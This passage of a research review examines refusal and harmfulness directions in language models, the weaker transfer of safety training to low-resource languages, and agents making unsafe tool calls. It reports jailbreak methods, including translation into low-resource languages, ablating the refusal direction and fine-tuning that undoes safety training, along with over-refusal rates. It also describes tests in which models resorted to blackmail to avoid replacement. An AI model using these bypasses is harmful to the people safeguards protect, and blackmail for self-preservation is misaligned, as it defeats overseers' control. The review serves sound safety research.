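A prompt's score is the inner product of its activation with v. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), v is (1, 0), and a new prompt with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. Another way to get a direction is to use the weights of a linear probe, a classifier that separates the groups by a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

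Both methods can detect something other than harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the harmful prompts in one popular dataset all end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another almost never do. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any direction. Small samples are another problem. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted probes to 10 prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where, as they acknowledge, any linear classifier separates the groups perfectly.

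Steering tests whether a direction affects behavior. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations or remove the part along v, then see how the output changes. For the new prompt above, adding 2v gives (4.5, 4), and removing the part along v gives (0, 4). Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so a good test also tries random vectors of the same length.

### Two signals at two positions

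Chat formats add a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the start of the model's turn. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024 by computing a difference of means at these tokens. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead took the difference of means at the last token of the user's instruction, which they call the harmfulness direction. They report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

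The model's mistakes indicate what its activations represent at two token positions. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activations, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, requests instead clustered by whether the model refused them. So a model can represent a request as harmful and, a few tokens later, be in the state that normally precedes a helpful answer.

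Steering harmless requests along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the model refuse, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

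This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that the direction promotes words that express refusal. If so, it would also produce "No" for the cake, whatever the model's judgment was.

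Two other findings suggest that the harm signal is more robust than the refusal signal. For some jailbreak prompts, the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal fell. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector, Latent Guard, which on Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, correctly classified 17.8%. Llama Guard 3 did better on plainly worded requests. When Llorente-Saguer set both detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful ones and Latent Guard caught 58%.

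### Harm signals before refusal training

If the concept of harm comes from pretraining, it should be detectable in models that have never learned to refuse. Llorente-Saguer tested four families of small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), each in a pretrained version, a chat version, and a chat version with its refusal direction removed. Directions fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one about 98% of the time. Within each family, this figure varied by at most 1.3 percentage points between versions, and removing the refusal direction changed it by no more than 0.3 points.

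In three of the four families, the pretrained model's direction for separating harmful from harmless requests worked nearly as well on the chat version as the chat version's own direction. In Gemma 3, fine-tuning had rotated the direction by 73°, but a newly fitted one worked well. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of request therefore seems to come from pretraining, at least for the plain English prompts in these tests.

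A small cosine between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction doesn't show that the model has two separate concepts if the directions were read at different tokens, although researchers often argue that it does. In these experiments, Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways, taking either the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens or the activation at the last token alone. The resulting directions were also about 73° apart, yet both detected harm well. The steering results and the clusters of mistakes are better evidence that the concepts are separate.

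### What refusal depends on in four models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through training. During pretraining, the model developed three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. Fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40°, and later training didn't move them further. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction computed the same way in the pretrained model, so most of it must have formed during fine-tuning.

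To test which information a refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgments and copied activations from one request to the other. Copying only part of the activations showed how much of the full effect that part could reproduce. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the full effect on OLMo's refusal signal. The table shows the result for moral content in general.

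| Moral directions copied | Effect on refusal reproduced | Effect on moral judgment reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Adding more moral content kept increasing the effect on OLMo's moral judgments but not on its refusals. OLMo apparently has a good deal of moral information that doesn't affect its refusals. But the confidence interval for the contrast between refusal and judgment includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most clearly harmful requests in a separate test, so there was little refusal behavior to explain.

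The other three models gave mixed results.

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Mainly harm | Copied activations |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainly harm | Correlation only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | Copied activations: moral content reproduces 85% of the effect, harm alone 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unclear | Copied activations: 54% and 38%, from only 19 pairs |

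In GPT-OSS, an OpenAI reasoning model, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.16, close to what Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2. But results from only two of the four models support the idea that refusal depends narrowly on harm, and only the evidence from OLMo includes a causal test. Refusal and moral judgment also overlap more in Llama than in OLMo. Removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60% in Llama and from 75% to 73% in OLMo.

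Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3.1 8B at first reversed 23% of its answers about whether a request was harmful, but this result did not hold up when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with a random direction of the same length as a control. In the repeat, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them toward "safe". The direction did reverse 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B, so only that model now supports the study's claim that the direction causes judgments of harm.

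### Training the two signals together

If a model represents a request as harmful but fails to refuse it, training could try to make its harm and refusal signals occur together. Chua and colleagues first measured both signals on requests that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had failed to refuse. Some requests produced a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal, some produced the reverse, and one group produced weak signals of both kinds. In many cases, the harm signal reappeared while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late for it to refuse.

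Their method, HARC, fine-tunes the model with LoRA. For a harmful prompt, p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, p_refusal is the corresponding cosine at the end of the prompt, and m is the minimum that both should reach:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

If m is 0.5, for example, a harmful prompt with a cosine of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0.4, all of it because the refusal cosine is below m. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive cosine. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also includes ordinary refusal training and a penalty for changing how the model answers harmless prompts.

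The table gives the average success rate of four types of jailbreak and the over-refusal rate in two tests.

| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Over-refusal (CoCoNot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
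| | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Ordinary training made both models safer but caused many more mistaken refusals, which HARC mostly avoided. Average scores on five tests of general ability also stayed level. Both methods used the same examples, so better data can't explain the difference. The penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts might explain part of it, because ordinary training had no such penalty.

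HARC's loss adds two separate terms, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, although its name stands for coupling them. The loss strengthens each signal on harmful prompts but doesn't directly make one trigger the other. The two directions still became much more similar in the trained layers, so the training had some of the intended effect. Later fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

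HARC helped least with the requests for which both signals had been weak. Their success rate fell only from 35% to 29% for Llama and from 42% to 34% for Qwen. Chua and colleagues conclude that their method amplifies the recognition a model already has but can't create it. The gradient of a cosine is largest when an activation is perpendicular to a direction, so they are mistaken when they argue that the training gradient is tiny for activations nearly perpendicular to the two directions. A simpler explanation, based on similarity, is that these requests had activations like those of harmless prompts, so training on ordinary harmful requests had little effect on them. Training on harmless prompts may even have kept their refusal signal low.

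### Why recognition could spread further than refusal

Pretraining text covers harm in news reports, novels, laws and arguments, so a model can learn a concept of harm that applies in many settings. Fine-tuning then has to connect that concept to refusal. According to the similarity account, it links refusal only to features that are active in the training examples, including some unrelated to harm. A new request that is just as harmful but lacks those unrelated features gets a weaker push toward refusal.

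In the earlier example of a non-English harmful request, the refusal score depended on which features fine-tuning relied on. But the harmfulness feature was 1 in every case, so a probe for it would always have detected the request.

An early version of this idea came from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models on requests in an artificial language. Each request combined a task with some text, and the combination determined whether the request was unsafe. The models then learned to give an empty answer to unsafe requests. The resulting weight changes acted mainly on inputs like the unsafe training examples and had almost no effect on safe ones.

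Jain and colleagues then replaced familiar task words in unsafe requests with synonyms that never appeared in the safety training. When the models carried out these requests, their activations resembled those for safe requests, and the changes from safety training barely affected those activations. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, activations for safe and unsafe requests also formed separate clusters.

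Jain and colleagues concluded that the model processes such inputs as if they were safe, but their measurements may not show whether it failed to recognize the harm. They measured activations at the point where the answer begins, and Zhao and colleagues later found that in chat models, activations there reflect whether the model will refuse. A model that represents the input as harmful but is about to comply could therefore produce the same result.

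The similarity explanation fits OLMo's largely new refusal direction and the requests that HARC hardly reached. It fits Llama 3.1 less well, because that model's refusals draw on broad moral content. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would train copies of the same pretrained model on different sets of refusals and then compare recognition of harm with refusal on unseen requests.

### Is refusal one general switch?

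Safety training might instead install a single switch that any sufficiently harmful request turns on. The original finding that one direction controls refusal seems to support this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The categories had different directions, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some near zero. Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal.

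Khindkar and Povarova saw something similar in Gemma 2 9B when users asked about its hidden instructions, which it normally declines to reveal. When they added the direction for harmful content, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions produced a rate of 1.1 to 2.2. This test used only ten prompts, though the effect appeared in all of them. In another test, they switched on internal features linked to harmful content while the model answered 50 harmless questions. It refused 8 of them and called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

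A single mechanism doesn't explain all refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates stayed at roughly 30% to 50% for incomplete questions, impossible tasks and other requests unrelated to safety. These remaining refusals must depend at least partly on something else.

These results suggest that different kinds of refusal share a final step, which several internal signals can trigger. This fits the similarity account, because safety training may connect only some harmful requests to that step. Recognizing harm isn't always enough to trigger it, since Zhao and colleagues' models answered some requests they recognized as harmful. Strengthening the shared step would also make the model refuse harmless requests. Developers would instead have to train the missing connection, using examples that resemble the harmful requests the model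 now answers.

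## Does safety training carry over to low-resource languages?

Translating a harmful request changes the tokens the model reads and the activations it computes, but not the request's meaning or the correct reply. If fine-tuning spreads by meaning, a refusal learned in English should appear in every language the model understands. If it spreads by pretrained similarity, the model should refuse less often in languages whose representations are less similar to those of English. Refusals should then be rarest in low-resource languages, because the pretraining data contains little text from which the model could learn to connect their words with English ones.

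The test is imperfect because machine translation can make a harmful request less clearly harmful, and developers rarely disclose how much of their safety training was in other languages.

### The gap in 2026

In 2023, researchers found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages often got past the refusals of leading chat models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated MultiJail, an early test of this weakness, on 13 more recent models. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and to 22.2% of those in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. But the gap was 17.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. The paper reports a gap of no more than one point for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although it also lists a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

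*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores in English and on a combined set of four languages that included English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the combined set, a quarter of which was English, so it must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. The perfect scores don't show that English training carried over, because the developers may also have trained those models to refuse in the other languages.

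The gap can be much larger in languages with less text. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, the study used only 14 requests per language and counted refusals by searching for mostly English phrases. The English requests were also blunt, while the others were framed as folklore, history or fiction, so the requests differed in meaning as well as language.

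Two studies used the same translated requests in every language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested three models in 14 languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik for a fourth model. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
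|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% | – |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% | – |
| Belarusian | – | – | – | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | – | – | – | 87.9% |
| Tajik | – | – | – | 92.0% |

These figures count every reply that isn't a refusal, including useless ones, so they overstate the harm. In Belarusian, for example, Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse 24% of requests but gave harmful answers to only 16%.

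Counting only harmful answers can make a model look safer in a language it barely understands. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101's rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but only because the model understood so little Yoruba.

In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages persists. They attribute it to uneven pretraining, a shortage of preference data in the low-resource languages, and poor transfer of safety representations. They don't combine the studies' refusal rates into one estimate, and some of the best-known results they cite come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

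Safety training can have side effects even in languages where it gives weaker protection. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that look harmful, in English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did in English, and in many of these cases it also gave less protection. If refusal had only transferred more weakly to these languages, over-refusal should have fallen along with protection. It looks more like the models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages.

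### English training that did carry over

The best evidence for transfer from English comes from a different safety task, toxicity mitigation. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt in 17 languages. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

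| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models may have improved less because Li and colleagues trained them with a form of LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent.

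To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at neurons in mGPT's multilayer perceptrons. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which inputs activate it and another that determines which tokens it promotes. They used an English toxicity classifier to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active while the model continued toxic prompts. Many promoted words with the same meaning in several languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activated them. Directly lowering the activations of these 36 neurons reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English preference training also lowered their activations in every language.

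This fits the kernel formula for a single weight matrix, in which training on one prompt affects another only if the two prompts overlap in both their incoming activations and their backward signals. Toxic prompts in different languages activate the same neurons, so their incoming activations overlap. Their backward signals also overlap because those neurons promote toxic words in several languages.

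Li and colleagues could also predict which languages would benefit most. They took 200 toxic prompts in each language and checked how often mGPT's activations for a prompt were more similar to those for its English translation than to those for other English prompts. This matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. Because it measures activation similarity before training, the result supports the similarity account quite directly.

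The study by Li and colleagues covers no low-resource languages because the toxicity scorer didn't support them. Refusal may also be harder to transfer than non-toxic writing. A model can become less toxic by reducing the activity of neurons that its languages already share, but to refuse, it has to learn to answer certain requests with a new kind of reply. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly to other languages.

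Later work found that languages also share some neurons for refusal. According to *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), translated harmful prompts activate the same safety neurons as English ones, at least for basic harms such as weapons and self-harm. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that the safety neurons for English overlapped substantially with those for several other languages, but those for many low-resource languages overlapped less with those of other languages.

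The overlap also depends on the layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that languages shared almost no safety features in the early layers of three models and many more in the middle layers. But the safety signal was strongest in the late layers, where English had the least overlap with other languages. A model could therefore represent a request similarly in two languages in its middle layers and still process it differently in its late layers.

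### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction from one language largely controls refusals in others, as expected if refusal works the same way in every language. Removing the English direction made models comply with most harmful requests in all 14 languages, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had about the same effect. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

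The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, so Wang and colleagues suggest another cause for the failures, which is that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measure this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups form tight clusters that lie far apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and less than 4% in German, so the score predicts refusals poorly outside English.

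Ivanova's replication tested whether the directions also transfer among low-resource languages. Qwen2.5 14B already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so removing a direction couldn't raise compliance much. Ivanova therefore divided the rise in compliance by the largest possible rise. If compliance rises from 92% to 99%, for example, the result is 7/8, or about 88%. The table gives this measure for every pair of languages, calculated from the reported compliance rates. A negative value means refusals became more common.

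| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

Ivanova concludes that transfer is graded: directions from languages in which the model refuses reliably, or fairly reliably, work broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably work anywhere. The second claim is too strong, since the Tajik direction removed 63% of the refusals in Belarusian, more than the Belarusian direction removed in Tajik. But the study didn't test random directions as a control, so some of that effect may come from disrupting the model. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are also noisy because the model refused few of them to begin with.

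A weak refusal direction in Bashkir doesn't show that Bashkir has its own refusal mechanism, because comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests can't tell us much about refusal in a language where the model seldom refuses.

The geometry only partly predicted these results. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, yet removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the remaining Bashkir refusals. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one in later layers, while the Tajik direction was most similar to it in earlier layers. Comparing languages at a single layer can therefore make them look less alike than they are.

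Silhouette scores broadly followed refusal in Ivanova's data, unlike in Wang and colleagues'. They fell from 0.36 in English and 0.17 in Belarusian to less than 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. But both studies measured activations just before the reply, which reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so poor separation there may result from the failure to refuse rather than cause it.

### Understanding, recognizing and refusing

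When a model answers a harmful request in Twi, it may have failed to understand the request, to represent it as harmful, or to refuse. Refusal directions alone aren't enough to distinguish these failures, since they concern only the refusal step, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models understood harmful requests by asking them to summarize each request's goal in English. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. On requests the models understood, harmful answers were about as common in those languages as in English (71.0% and 67.9%). On requests they didn't understand, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. Poor understanding therefore made the models look safer. But they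 already answered most harmful requests in English, so switching languages could not lower their refusal rate much.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) checks whether harmfulness can still be read from a model's activations when requests are in low-resource languages. In several cases, harmful and harmless requests were easy to separate, although the model seldom refused the harmful ones. Adding a direction taken from high-resource languages restored refusals in Qwen2.5 7B. Lower-resource languages needed more of this direction added, and their harmful requests had started with a smaller component along it. So these models seem to detect the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

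Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English signal remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts, once in English (r) and once in the other language (r′), and calculated:

retained signal = (r · r′) / (r · r)

For example, if r is (4, 0) and r′ is (1, 3), the retained signal is 4/16, or 25%. At layer 16 of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained signal was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%.

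A classifier can easily separate harmful from harmless requests in a language that retains little of the English signal. For example, if every harmful request in that language scores 1 on the English direction and every harmless one scores 0, the classifier separates them perfectly, even if harmful English requests score 10. But some of the retained signals were negative, such as −7% for Swahili in Mistral, and a weak version of the English signal can't explain those.

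Oppong and colleagues think the models understand these requests but don't map them onto the boundary between safe and harmful requests in English. Their best example is a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. They also rewrote each literal translation to suit the local culture. The two versions shifted activations away from safe prompts in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because both shifts are measured from the same average for safe prompts. Any general difference between the safe and harmful sets, such as length or topic, would make the two shifts similar.

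Native speakers who read the outputs often found that the models understood poorly, especially in Twi and Amharic. The models also split Amharic into many small tokens, which may distort the activations before the models judge whether a request is harmful. The models probably fail at both mapping and understanding, in proportions that vary by language and model.

### Repairing the shared pathways

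If refusals fail because prompts in other languages don't activate the English refusal mechanism, training could strengthen that connection. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first identifies neurons that contribute more to refusals than to ordinary answers. It then links neurons in neighboring layers if they were active together or if changing one affected the other. The resulting pathways in English partly overlapped with those in other languages.

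In Qwen3 8B, replacing the activations in the shared pathways with their averages for harmless prompts raised the share of translated harmful requests that succeeded from 33% to 92% on one benchmark. Doing the same to random pathways of equal size had almost no effect.

Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the weights in the English pathways, less than 1% of each model, on English refusals and their translations. They explain why this should work with a version of the one-step formula. If g is the gradient of the loss on English refusals, g′ is the gradient for another language, and α is the weight given to the translated examples, one step changes the other language's loss by about:

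−η × [(g′ · g) + α(g′ · g′)]

The first term, gradient similarity, can be negative, but the second can't. Suppose g is (2, 0) and g′ is (−1, 2). Then g′ · g is −2, so training on English alone makes refusals in the other language less likely. Adding the translations with a weight of 1 contributes 5, which brings the total to 3, so the loss falls. Miao and colleagues showed that harmful prompts changed the shared neurons' activity in similar ways across languages, more so in languages with more pretraining text. They didn't measure g or g′.

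The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on MultiJail, averaged over 12 languages, when the training data stayed the same but the set of trainable weights changed.

| Weights trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| LoRA | 2.5% | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| English safety pathways | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

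Targeting the safety pathways made a large difference for Qwen3. For Llama, most of the improvement came from the translated data, since training random pathways also removed most of the failures. For Gemma, LoRA did as well as the targeted method.

Training the pathways on English refusals alone worked well for Gemma but less clearly for Qwen3. In a separate comparison, Gemma's attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9%. Qwen3's rate was 23.4% after English-only training, compared with 8.3% when the training included translations. Qwen3's starting rate differs between the paper's comparisons, so it's unclear whether English-only training helped it at all. Training on translations into some languages can also protect others. When Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data, the attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%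 on average, though only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

The side effects were small. Scores on multilingual mathematics and knowledge tests hardly changed. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest fell for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3, which gained the most from the targeting.

Other repairs can make models less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which researchers taught open models to refuse by copying another model's answers. Ambiguous refusals in the copied data raised the success of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points until the researchers filtered them out. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite evidence that teaching a model a new language from harmless text can weaken its existing safety training.

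### Similarity, language family or amount of data?

Li and colleagues' matching accuracy predicted transfer well, but the languages that matched English best were its Romance and Germanic relatives. The languages with the smallest drops in toxicity, including Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The correlation therefore can't separate the effects of representation similarity, relatedness to English and the amount of pretraining text.

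Language family is the weakest of these explanations. Tajik is Indo-European, like English, and Yoruba is not, but Qwen2.5 14B refused less often in Tajik than in Yoruba. Language family also can't explain why the retained signal for Swahili was 27% in Llama and negative in Mistral, since Swahili's relation to English is the same for both models.

More evidence supports the amount of data as an explanation. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measured how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of a prompt. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, it ran the corresponding pretrained layer on the same input and treated the difference in output as fine-tuning's contribution. It then summed the pretrained outputs and the differences separately across layers and compared the sizes of the two sums. If the pretrained sum has size 3 and the fine-tuning sum has size 1, fine-tuning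 contributes 25%.

For harmful prompts in Llama 2 13B, the share contributed by fine-tuning was highest in English, followed by Japanese and Hungarian, and lowest in Swahili and Malayalam, the same order as their shares of web text. We'd expect this order if the model relies more on its pretraining prior in languages with less data. But in Gemma 7B, fine-tuning usually contributed less to Japanese prompts than to Swahili and Malayalam ones. The measure also ignores direction, so a large contribution may not favor refusal.

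The amount of training data in each language also fails to explain some differences in refusal. Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests about three times as often in Korean as in Thai, although Korean isn't usually considered the lower-resource of the two. Belarusian has far fewer speakers than Yoruba or Tajik, but it is close to Russian, and Qwen2.5 14B may represent it partly through what it learned from Russian text. If so, safety training can carry over to a language through a well-resourced relative, and judging by the language's own share of the data would underestimate how well it carries over.

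Representation similarity is therefore probably a better predictor than language family, but none of these studies shows in a direct comparison that it predicts better than the amount of data. The two are linked, because more text in a language is one of the main things that brings its representations closer to those of English. The similarity measure also has to suit the task. General sentence matching worked for toxicity, but Ivanova's results show that even the similarity of refusal directions can mislead when it is measured at the wrong layer.

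## Does safety training in chat carry over to tool-using agents?

An agent can transfer money or export patient records with a single tool call, before anyone reads its explanation. Refusal training in chat teaches a model what to write in response to harmful requests. According to the similarity account, that training should affect tool calls only to the extent that an agent's context resembles a chat prompt.

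### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models. They wrote each harmful request both as plain chat and in versions that gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, including those that requested protected data or left a required approval blank. The last two columns of the table cover only requests the model had refused in chat.

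| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call when the system prompt stressed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions also specified which tools to use, so their wording may explain some of the gap.

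In every model except Llama, activations had a smaller component along the refusal direction with tools than in chat. In all five models, a smaller component predicted an unsafe call. Refusal training therefore seems to have a weaker effect when models use tools, as the similarity account would suggest. But restoring the component to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, almost always by stopping the model from calling any tool.

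*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes made a forbidden tool call and also refused in their text. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized. The study scored only the text after the last call, so some of these models may have looked up the data, recognized it as sensitive and then declined to share it.

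The gap can be modest in stronger models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Access to tools raised every model's rate of failing to refuse, including Claude Opus 4.6's, which rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

### Three explanations for Claude 4's misbehavior

Nobody asked the models for anything harmful in the tests that exposed Claude 4's problem. Anthropic gave them a harmless business goal and let them send emails and read sensitive information. The models then faced either replacement by a newer version or a conflict between their goal and the company's plans. Models from every developer tested sometimes committed acts such as blackmail when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach the goal.

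Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behavior. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or other training, such as capability training, might have generalized badly. They favor the third explanation, that safety training left out agent work, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

Their evidence is that the misbehavior was reduced both by better safety examples and by documents that changed the prior while the fine-tuning stayed the same. Misbehavior also kept falling during further reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model that had received neither improvement. If training had been causing the problem, more training should have made it worse.

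That last argument counts against the first explanation but barely weakens the second. The reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it left out the capability training that causes the misbehavior according to the second explanation. A successful remedy also doesn't identify the cause, since better examples could reduce misbehavior whatever its cause.

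The worse behavior under names other than Claude is more specific evidence for a fallback. Similarity easily explains it, because the scenario and safety training can have the name in common, but the persona explanation fits equally well. Misbehavior was still fairly common under the name Claude, so only part of what safety training had taught carried over with the name.

### Tool definitions that the model never needed

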